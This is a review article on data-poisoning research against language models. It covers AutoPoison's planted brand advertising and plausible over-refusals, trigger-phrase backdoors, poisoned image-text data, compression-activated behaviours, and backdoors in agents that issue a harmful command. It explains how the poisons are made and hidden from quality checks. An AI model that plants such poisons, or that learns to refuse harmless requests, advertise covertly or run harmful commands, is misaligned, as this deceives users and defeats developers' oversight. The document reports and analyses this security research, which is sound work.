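# Manli Shu's AutoPoison study and later research on poisoned training data

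## The AutoPoison experiment of 2023

AutoPoison is a method for tampering with the examples used to train a language model to follow instructions, so that the model advertises a brand or refuses to answer harmless questions. Manli Shu, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, devised it with five co-authors. They presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023).

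A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers then train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Pretraining often takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but Shu and colleagues point to projects that got good results from instruction tuning on about 10,000 conversations, with answers supplied by volunteers or other models. They worried that if so few examples can shape how a model responds, a modest number of bad ones might corrupt its behavior. Some crowd-sourced projects also let contributors sign up anonymously.

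Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Much of the older research dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and distinguished two kinds of poison. A dirty-label poison has a visibly wrong label, such as "speed limit" on a photograph of a stop sign, while a clean-label poison looks correct to a person who inspects it. Some attacks also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied trigger phrases at about the same time as AutoPoison. AutoPoison itself has no trigger. Its poisoned examples use ordinary requests picked at random, and the behaviour can appear in response to any request.

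Shu earned a doctorate at Maryland between 2019 and 2023 under the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, and in January 2024 joined Salesforce's AI research group to work on models that handle images as well as text. Shu's views on poisoning appear mainly in co-authored papers, but the doctoral dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Systems* (2023), has a chapter on AutoPoison. In it, Shu contrasts older attacks, which might make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, with newer ones that exploit a model's ability to write, and treats the newer ones as potentially more harmful.

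### The attacker and the method

The attacker in the study can add a certain number of examples to a training set, but never sees the model and has no control over it during or after training. Shu and colleagues also required the poisons to be clean-label, a term that had to be adapted from classification, where the label is a category. In instruction tuning, the label is the whole response, and an open-ended request has no single right answer to compare it with. They therefore defined clean-label responses as ones that are grammatical, make sense and still respond to the instruction, which rules out stuffing the data with random words.

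The attack also differs from most earlier poisoning in its purpose. The attacker wants the model to work as well as before, but with one added behaviour. Shu and colleagues tried two such behaviours. The first is content injection, in which the model mentions a chosen brand or link in its answers. An advertiser might want this as a form of search-engine optimisation, and the researchers remark that a model's owner could use the same technique to place promotions. The second is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests and gives plausible reasons, so that users take the refusals for the usual caution of such systems.

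To make a poisoned example, the attacker starts with a clean one, consisting of an instruction *p* and its response *r*. The attacker sends *p* to a second language model, the "oracle", with an added directive to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as naming a hamburger chain. The oracle generates a new response, *r*_adv, which the attacker stores with the original *p*, leaving out the directive. The stored example therefore looks like an ordinary question with a fluent answer.

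One reason to have a language model write the poisoned responses is convenience. Another, according to Shu and colleagues, is that text from one language model is highly predictable to others, so training can make such responses more likely without changing much else in the model. They did not test that mechanism separately, but they did compare AutoPoison with a cruder attack they call the hand-crafted baseline. For content injection, the baseline inserts one fixed phrase naming the brand at a random point in the original response. For over-refusal, it uses the same stock refusal as the response to every poisoned instruction.

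### What the poisoned models did

The main experiments used OPT, a family of openly available pretrained models, in versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training data were 52,000 instructions with responses written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the oracle was GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model from the same company. Shu and colleagues randomly selected 5,200 examples as candidates for poisoning. They poisoned 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the dataset (520, 1,040, 2,600 or 5,200 examples) and left the remaining candidates with their original responses. Two goals, two kinds of poison and four poisoning ratios gave 16 models at each size, or 48 in all.

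They tested the models on 15,011 instructions from Dolly, a dataset that people wrote for the software company Databricks. Dolly was a sensible choice because the training examples were machine-generated and covered a different mix of tasks. If a model showed a learned habit on Dolly, the habit had carried over to requests unlike the ones it was trained on.

Shu and colleagues measured content injection by the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's at least once. This share rose with the poison ratio, and rose further with AutoPoison than with the hand-crafted insertions. Larger OPT models learned to mention McDonald's more readily than smaller ones, which the researchers attributed to their greater ability to generalise. One poisoned model listed McDonald's first when asked for Sweden's most famous companies. Another, asked about a favourite *Calvin and Hobbes* strip, described one in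 which Calvin talks Hobbes into visiting the restaurant.

Shu and colleagues plot how often each model named the brand but do not state the rates. The axis is marked from 0 to 6%, so even the worst-affected model left the brand out of the great majority of its answers. The rates are still far above chance. In a later experiment with different models, *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reports a rate of at most 0.07% for unattacked models on 1,500 Dolly instructions, or about one answer in the whole test. There are two reasons to expect low rates in the AutoPoison experiment. No trigger distinguished the poisoned examples, so a model that had perfectly learned the dataset with 10% poisoned examples would be expected to name the brand in roughly one answer in ten. Shu and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable next token, and a habit found in a tenth of the training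 answers will seldom be the most probable continuation.

The choice of brand mattered little. Shu's team repeated the injection with the name of an obscure restaurant, an invented company and a link to a video, and all three worked. The invented company had the largest effect. The model trained on the link reproduced it exactly and presented it to suit the conversation, as a recipe in one answer and as a guide to planning a date in another. The attack also did not require a commercial oracle, since Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, produced poisoned data that was about as effective.

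The finding about size rests on only three models from the OPT family, and results from two other models complicate it. Shu and colleagues also ran the injection attack on Meta's Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are close in size to the largest OPT model tested. At poison ratios up to 5%, Llama-7B named the brand about as often as OPT-6.7B did, while Llama-2-7B was more resistant, so something other than parameter count affected the results. The paper notes that Llama-2 is the more recent release, but the team ran no experiment to explain the difference.

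Over-refusal is harder to score, because a model may apologise for being unable to help and then help anyway. Shu and colleagues therefore counted only "informative refusals", which decline the request and give a reason. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to classify the answers and report that its classifications largely agreed with their own. By this measure AutoPoison worked at all three model sizes, but the pattern differed from content injection, with the 1.3-billion-parameter model learning the behaviour fastest. Poisoned models declined to say which US state is the largest, how aeroplanes fly and how to fix an air conditioner, giving an excuse suited to each question. None of those questions had been in the training data. Giving the oracle a more elaborate directive raised the number of refusals again.

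The numbers are again small. The axis on the chart of refusals is marked up to 400, which would be 2.7% of the test answers. The counts may also be too low, because the authors first discarded every answer that lacked a stock phrase found in all the training refusals, to reduce calls to the judge. This would have missed any refusal worded differently.

The hand-crafted attack scored poorly here, and its score fell as the poison ratio rose. This is partly due to how the score was measured. The stock refusal gives no specific reason, so even a model that learned it perfectly would produce refusals that do not count as informative. Shu's team also removed duplicates where a model copied the template word for word. The comparison shows that AutoPoison teaches a model to invent new excuses, but it provides little evidence about which method makes a model less helpful overall.

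### How well hidden the poison was

Shu and colleagues make two separate claims about stealth, that the poisoned examples look normal and that the poisoned models do too.

They computed three scores for the 5,200 candidate examples. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so fluent, ordinary prose scores low. Coherence measures how close a response is in meaning to its instruction. MAUVE compares two collections of texts, here the poisoned responses and the originals, and a score of 1 means they match.

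| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| AutoPoison, content injection | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| AutoPoison, over-refusal | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Hand-crafted, content injection | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Hand-crafted, over-refusal | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The perplexity scores support the claim well. The machine-written refusals are more fluent than the clean text, and the machine-written advertisements are only slightly less fluent, while the hand-crafted versions are easy to spot. The other measures are less favorable. The machine-written advertisements follow their instructions less closely than the hand-crafted ones do, because inserting a single phrase leaves the rest of a good answer intact. Although the refusals are individually fluent, their MAUVE score of 0.34 means that as a group they are quite different from the original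 responses.

The result that least supports the claim is in the paper's appendix. Shu and colleagues had the oracle write poisoned responses to the questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and used GPT-4 to grade them. Clean responses averaged 8.07 and those mentioning the brand averaged 7.95, but refusals averaged 4.36. GPT-3.5-turbo gave higher scores overall, but it still rated refusals lower than clean responses, at 6.71 compared with 8.93. An automatic quality check could therefore detect the refusal poisons, though it would probably miss the advertisements.

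Shu's team replies that the poisons will sit among a much larger number of clean examples, whose own scores vary a good deal. This is right against someone who looks only at a dataset's average quality, because at a poison ratio of 1%, the gap between 8.07 and 4.36 would lower the average by about 0.04. It is a weaker answer to someone who grades every example and reads the worst ones. Dilution would not hide the refusals from that person, though they would also have to read many clean examples, since the gap is only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the clean scores.

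A polite refusal to name the largest US state meets the study's standard for a clean-label poison because it is grammatical and stays on topic, but a person who read the question and answer together would still mark it wrong. The advertisements fit the term better, at least when the brand appears in an otherwise sound answer. All the stealth tests were automatic, and the paper reports no trial in which human inspectors tried to find the poisoned examples in a mixed dataset.

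Only some of the evidence about the poisoned models' quality is informative. Their answers to the Dolly instructions stayed fluent and relevant. For the largest OPT model, poisoning 10% of the training data with the injection attack raised perplexity from 2.55 to 2.78 and lowered coherence from 0.68 to 0.66, and the refusal attack had only a slightly larger effect. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model can pick out true statements, the poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter models scored within one standard deviation of the clean one.

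MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, could hardly have shown any harm from poisoning, because the clean model already scored close to chance. It got 25.39%, and guessing gives 25% because every question has four options. Both AutoPoison models scored 25.36%, which Shu and colleagues take as a sign that the attack does no general harm. The MT-Bench scores have much the same weakness. GPT-4 gave the clean model 2.03 and each AutoPoison model 2.14, on questions where the clean sample responses averaged 8.07. Shu and colleagues ran these benchmarks only on the 1.3-billion-parameter version, so they leave open whether a capable model would keep its abilities after the same poisoning.

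### Limits of the study

Shu and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They developed no way to filter out the poisoned examples, and they leave defence to later work, apart from advising developers to use trusted data. Their automatic count of refusals needs checking against the judgement of a wider group than the authors. The oracle did not always follow the directive, so some of the examples they counted as poisoned may not have been. If so, the same number of fully effective examples would have had a stronger effect than they measured.

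The design has two more limits. The dataset always held 52,000 examples, so 520 poisons were always 1% of it and 5,200 were always 10%. The results therefore do not show whether a model responds to the number of poisons or to their share of the dataset. An attacker would need to know which, because 520 poisons would be only 0.1% of a dataset ten times as large. The researchers also tested each model immediately after the poisoned instruction tuning. Developers of commercial assistants commonly go on to train their models on human preferences with reinforcement learning, and the 2023 results do not show whether the tendency to mention McDonald's would survive that training.

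## A concurrent study by Wan and colleagues, and the later reuse of AutoPoison

In May 2023 Alexander Wan and three co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, released a study of poisoned instruction tuning that used trigger phrases. Like Shu's team, they worried about datasets that outsiders can add to, and they noted that OpenAI had trained earlier models partly on its customers' prompts. They asked what an attacker could achieve by adding a small number of examples to such a dataset without seeing the model. The attacker picks a phrase, such as a politician's name, and wants the model to go wrong whenever the phrase appears, even on tasks the attacker did not poison.

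### Two attacks with a trigger

Wan and colleagues used models from Tk-Instruct, an openly available family made by instruction-tuning the T5 language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. For the first attack, the team trained them on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. Half the datasets were for classifying a text's sentiment and half for classifying whether it was toxic. The team spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the ten datasets. Every poisoned example contained the name of a fictional spy and had a positive label.

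They then tested the models on thirteen other classification tasks, on topics including product and food reviews, hate speech and attacks on people's identity. All the test texts were negative and contained the spy's name, so a model that labeled one positive made the error the attacker wanted.

The dirty-label version used hostile texts falsely labeled as positive. With 100 of these, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. The clean-label version used texts that really were positive. With this version, the model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The team found that this version needed at least 100 examples to work well.

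Wan's team chose the poisoned texts by reasoning from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights. An example with a positive label raises the trigger phrase's weight most if the phrase appears in it many times and the classifier predicted that the text was negative. The researchers therefore replaced other names in existing datasets with the spy's name and searched for texts with both properties.

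With 100 dirty-label examples, the selected texts caused errors on 69.2% of the sentiment tests and 70.7% of the toxicity tests, while randomly chosen texts caused errors on 83.8% and 37.7%. Selection helped the behaviour spread from one kind of task to another, but it did not make the attack stronger everywhere. All four figures are below the headline rate of 92.8%, although the number and kind of poisons were the same, so that rate is probably near the top of what this attack achieves.

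The 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of the training data, which combined ten datasets of about 500 examples each, or roughly 5,000 in total. That share is within the 1% to 10% that AutoPoison used. Wan's team also trained the models on the data ten times, compared with three for AutoPoison, and found that the attack grew much stronger with more passes. The experiment therefore does not show that 100 examples would be enough in a dataset of 50,000.

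The second attack aimed to make the model useless on any task when the trigger phrase appeared. The team trained on 756 tasks, poisoned between 2 and 72 of them, and tested on 119 others, such as writing a title for a text, rewording a question and judging whether one statement follows from another. They inserted the phrase into the test inputs and measured how many points a model lost on each task's usual scoring scale. The more effective version of the attack lowered scores by 39.3 points on average, and the poisoned model often replied with a character or two. Part of this loss comes from the test itself, since changing a name in the input can make the reference answer wrong, and even an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points.

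In this attack, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. When the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the loss was 10.6 points, hardly more than for the unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks raised the loss to 42.9–46.0 points. Five poisoned examples per task caused a loss of 38.8 points, nearly as much as larger numbers did.

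The two attacks gave opposite results on model size. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the 770-million-parameter one, and the 11-billion-parameter model made no more only because the 3-billion one was already near the maximum. Wan's team called this trend alarming because developers keep building larger models. In the second attack, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest 25.0. Larger models may learn a simple association faster and be less prone to produce gibberish, but the researchers did not test that explanation. With AutoPoison, too, larger OPT models learned to advertise more readily, while the middle-sized one learned to refuse fastest. The results do not support a general rule that larger models are easier to poison, because the effect of size depends on the behaviour the attack is meant to produce.

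### How the two studies differ

| | Wan and colleagues | AutoPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A chosen phrase in the input | None |
| Goal | Positive verdicts on texts with the phrase, or useless output | A brand name or a plausible refusal in a fluent answer |
| Visibility of the poison | Correct labels in one version, plainly wrong outputs in the others | Fluent and on topic, though the refusals do not help the user |
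| Measure of success | Share of negative texts called positive, or points lost on a task | Share of answers naming the brand, or number of refusals with a reason |

The difference in triggers explains most of the gap between the 92.8% success rate Wan's team reported and AutoPoison's rates of a few percent. Wan's team put the trigger in every test text, and every poisoned training example paired it with a positive label, so a model that learned the pattern perfectly would score close to 100%. Their models also chose from only a few labels, whereas AutoPoison's had to name the brand unprompted in free text. The two rates therefore cannot show which attack is stronger.

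A trigger phrase lets an attacker control when the behaviour appears and keeps it out of ordinary tests, but the phrase has to appear in what users write. AutoPoison needs no trigger, so its behaviour can reach any user, but a developer who reads enough ordinary answers will also come across it.

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues said they were the first to study the "exploitability" of instruction-tuned models. They used the term for planting a behaviour that serves the attacker in answers that otherwise work, rather than flipping a model's predictions or making it output random words. They also described their clean-label setting as more practical than the dirty-label attack that Wan's team used on generation tasks.

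The second contrast is accurate but leaves out the half of Wan's study in which correctly labelled examples produced the 55.6% to 77.6% results. Wan's team also required a clean label to be correct and valid, a stricter standard than Shu's.

The claim to be first depends on how narrowly one defines exploitability. A model that calls every text about a certain politician positive, or lets abuse through a toxicity filter when the text contains a certain name, already serves someone's interests while working normally on everything else. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes an earlier attack on free text, in which Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov trained models to slip propaganda or a chosen opinion into summaries and translations. That attack did not target instruction tuning. AutoPoison added a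 cheap way to plant such behaviours in open-ended answers through instruction-tuning data alone, without a trigger.

### Related attacks and AutoPoison's place among them

In a third study from 2023, *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues put the trigger in the instruction by rewriting the sentence that tells the model what to do, leaving the input texts and their correct labels unchanged. Chaowei Xiao, one of Shu's co-authors, also worked on this study. On four classification datasets, the most effective kind of rewritten instruction made models give the attacker's chosen label 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for the best of the older methods, which alter the input text. Further training on another of the four datasets did little to remove the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded between 73.9% and 100% of the time. The study covered only classification,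 and Xu and colleagues left open-ended writing for later work.

Virtual Prompt Injection, which Jun Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to AutoPoison. The poisoned model answers as if the attacker had added a hidden instruction to the user's request, for example to describe a certain politician negatively. Similarly, AutoPoison's attacker gives the oracle a directive and then deletes it from the stored training example. But Yan's attacker decides when the hidden instruction applies, whereas AutoPoison's directive applies to requests of every kind.

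Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models. Their discussion of instruction tuning covers four studies, by Wan, Xu, Yan and Chen. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to give a model a general slant. The reviewers don't include AutoPoison in this discussion, but they cite it elsewhere for using perplexity to check whether a poisoned model still writes well.

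AutoPoison fits awkwardly into the reviewers' scheme. In the basic attack they describe, a model behaves normally on clean inputs and misbehaves on inputs with a trigger, and they measure the two separately, as "clean performance" and "attack success rate". Their scheme also allows for an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the input unchanged, and AutoPoison matches that description. But then there is no separate set of clean inputs. Shu's team measured fluency on the same answers they checked for the brand, and a successful refusal is itself a loss of performance.

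The reviewers also propose measuring how much people agree with the labels in poisoned data, instead of just declaring an attack clean-label or not, as most researchers do. AutoPoison's advertisements would probably score higher on this measure than its refusals.

### Reuse and correction by a group in Zurich

The most detailed follow-up came from researchers at ETH Zurich, who used AutoPoison's data to study model compression. People who run language models on their own computers often compress them first to save memory. In three papers from 2024 and 2025, the researchers found that a model with a planted behaviour could act normally until it was compressed. They reused AutoPoison's two goals, poisoned examples and scoring methods, and tested on 1,500 of the Dolly instructions.

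In the first paper, *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, compressed models refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests and mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of answers. The group noted that this refusal rate was far higher than AutoPoison's and concluded that compression exposes models to a much stronger attack than poisoned instruction data does.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. Shu's attacker could only contribute some of the training data, while the Zurich attacker owned the model, trained it and published the result. The Zurich group planted the behaviour by training on the 5,200 poisoned examples alone, whereas AutoPoison's strongest setting mixed the same number with 46,800 clean ones. The two groups also tested different models and used different judges to count refusals. Any of these differences could have raised the refusal rate, even if compression had no effect.

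The Zurich group planted the behaviour by training on nothing but refusals, which should make a model refuse nearly everything. The compressed models refused surprisingly few requests, between 23.4% and 39.1%. A year later, in *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) reused the refusal data on a newer and larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and got refusal rates of 21.7% to 29.3%. With the advertising data, the same model named the brand in 48.5% to 86.9% of its answers.

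Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in the group's third paper, *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. They report that many of the original refusal examples did not contain refusals, which significantly limited the effect they could measure. Shu had instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to explain why it could not answer, but the model sometimes answered anyway. In one example, the instruction asks for three countries in South America. The supposedly poisoned response opens with the usual remark about being an AI language model, then says that it can certainly answer and correctly names Brazil, Argentina and Colombia.

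The Zurich group rebuilt the refusal data by having a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the same 5,200 queries under a directive that pushed harder for a refusal. They also rebuilt the advertising examples so that the brand name appeared several times, whereas it had typically appeared only once in the originals. They dropped AutoPoison's preliminary filter, which had discarded any answer without a stock phrase about being an AI, because the new refusals did not all use that wording.

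With the new data, refusal rates after compression reached 98.7% and brand mentions reached 99.5%. The rise can't all be credited to better data, because the group had also changed the compression method, the models and the training procedure. In their least effective setting, one model refused only 21.4% of requests.

### What the correction means for the 2023 results

Shu and colleagues had warned that some of the oracle's responses might not follow the directive. The Zurich finding confirms that some did not, which affects several of their results on over-refusal.

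The stated poison ratios for this attack were too high. If half of the poisoned examples had answered the question, for instance, a stated ratio of 10% would really have been 5%. The attack was therefore stronger per example than it appeared. In Shu's own follow-up test, a more elaborate directive produced more refusals, possibly because it made the oracle refuse more often.

Some of the poisoned models' answers seem to reflect the mixed data. When asked how aeroplanes fly, one model replied that it could give a general answer but not a detailed one. Another did much the same when asked why the Allies invaded Normandy. Shu's team correctly presented these answers as refusals, but a model trained partly on answers that begin like refusals might well learn to hedge this way.

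The correction weakens the evidence on stealth. Shu's team computed the fluency and relevance of the refusal examples over all 5,200 responses, including those that answered the question. Actual refusals would probably look less like the clean data. The average grade of 4.36 out of 10 that GPT-4 gave to sample refusals has the same problem if some of those samples contained proper answers. So the correction makes the refusal attack look more powerful but easier to detect.

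The advertising results still largely hold, since the Zurich group complained only about how seldom those examples named the brand. The comparison between the two goals is less reliable. AutoPoison produced fewer refusals than advertisements, but the faulty examples could account for some of that gap, so the gap is not good evidence that refusing is harder to teach.

### Shadowcast and models that read images

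In Shadowcast, a study with Yuancheng Xu and others that appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, Shu examined data poisoning in models that process images as well as text. Each poisoned example pairs an accurate description with a picture that the attacker has slightly altered. A person checking the pair would notice nothing wrong, but the alteration makes the model process the picture as something else, so the model learns to associate the text with the wrong subject.

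The team tried both to make a model misidentify what it saw, such as taking one American politician for another, and to make it tell a misleading story, such as presenting junk food as healthy. As few as 50 poisoned examples were enough, and the poisons also worked on models with a different architecture from the one the attacker had used to prepare them. Shadowcast meets the clean-label standard better than AutoPoison's refusals do, because its text correctly describes the picture. An ordinary photograph of the chosen subject triggers the behaviour, without any special phrase.

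## How few poisoned documents are needed, and whether the behaviour lasts

The 2023 studies left open whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, and whether a planted behaviour survives later training. If success depends on the number, a larger dataset offers no extra protection, even at trillions of tokens.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" work as showing that backdoors deliberately trained into models survive clean safety training. But an outsider can only slip some documents into the training data and lacks the owner's control over the rest of training, so evidence about outsiders has to come from experiments that limit the attacker in the same way.

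### The number of poisoned documents or their share

Early research on poisoned pretraining data measured the poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and let the attacker write 0.1% of the training text. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so that share was about 100 million tokens. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears, still worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. But in a dataset of fixed size, lowering the share also lowers the number of poisoned tokens, so the results don't show whether the attack's success depends on the share or the number.

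Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied model size, the amount of training data and the number of poisoned documents separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight datasets and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

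The team measured success by how much perplexity rose when the trigger appeared. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

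Souly's team found the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison ratios between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to AutoPoison, which also poisons the instruction data. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An equation the researchers fitted to the results gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, but they caution that other equations could fit the same results. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced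 success rates above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

Clean data probably does so little to weaken a backdoor because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence about what should follow it.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a certain user name. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. A copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German for 72.0% of prompts containing the user name and for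 none of the others. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were.

Clarke's team suggests that the clean lists work by contrast. The name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists ties German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it disappeared when the team removed the name from them.

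This matters for Souly's fine-tuning result because those datasets had a built-in contrast. For every harmful request that contained the trigger and received a compliant answer, the team included one that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Only the number of ordinary, harmless examples varied independently. The experiment shows that harmless examples do not dilute a backdoor much, but it does not show how few poisoned examples would be enough without the matching refusals.

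The share of poisoned data still matters when the poisoning isn't aimed at a particular behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data in this untargeted way. The model's predictions of clean text got worse as the poison ratio rose, roughly following a power law.

### Whether later training removes the behaviour

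Souly's team tested the 72 models on the pretraining task itself, before any post-training (the training that follows pretraining). They acknowledge that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, but their smaller experiments suggest that clean training weakens backdoors. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language switch. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

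The team also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar procedure cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favours the defender because the new examples directly discourage German answers, and a developer who did not know what an attacker had planted could not choose examples so well.

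Zhang's team had tried a more ordinary sequence in 2024, with instruction tuning followed by preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. They planted four behaviours in separate models, each at a poison ratio of 0.1%:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, most clearly above 1 billion parameters |
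| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favouring one product, or a false claim, over another | No | Persisted |

By "persisted", Zhang and colleagues mean that the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones, which is a lenient standard. The behaviour that did not persist is the one that safety training opposes most directly, because the post-training data included harmful requests with safe answers. The researchers offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to answer such requests coherently. Training covered only about 5% of the text in a full run, and the models often produced muddled text when the trigger was present.

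Further training on clean data does not always weaken a planted behaviour. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned data for models that reason step by step, reports that an attack succeeded 81.0% of the time before such training and 80.0% after it.

Hu's team ran the fullest test, with a more dangerous behaviour. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The attacker's aim was to make the agent issue a particular harmful command when a trigger appeared. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, in three stages of post-training: instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

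The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with the behaviour in any of 32 attempts | Single attempts with the behaviour |
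|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the figures for 32 attempts, which are much higher than those for one. A behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing on each attempt has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is a fair way to estimate the attacker's chance of success, but the single-attempt rate better shows how often the agent misbehaves.

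The two measures together also show that the rare string worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had had the same 1.8% chance of triggering the harmful command on each attempt, about 44% would have triggered it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

The behaviour appeared more often after post-training than before it. In the largest model, with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of conversations with users. The rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean agents.

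These results varied between runs and with the wording of the poisoned documents. The rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The figures in the table come from the more effective of two writing styles. With the other style, the largest model's 32-attempt rates were only 3.2% and 0.0%.

Hu's team also tried much smaller amounts of poison. None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents showed the behaviour after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The main experiments, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, used about 500,000 poisoned documents.

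These smaller tests were single runs, and their results do not follow a consistent pattern. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a rate of 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, lower than with 2,500 documents, but 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had seen less text. Still, the tests show that 250 documents is not a general threshold. That number was enough for one simple behaviour that the researchers measured before post-training. Issuing a specific command as an agent is harder to learn, and that behaviour had to survive three more stages of training.

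### Larger models

In Hu's main experiments, every model was trained on the same amount of text and poisoned data, so model size probably explains the higher rates in larger models. Wan's team found in 2023 that one attack worked better on larger models and another worked worse, but they compared only three models.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. In separate datasets, the poisoned examples trained the models to comply with harmful requests, to speak negatively about a particular politician, or to write insecure code when a trigger appeared.

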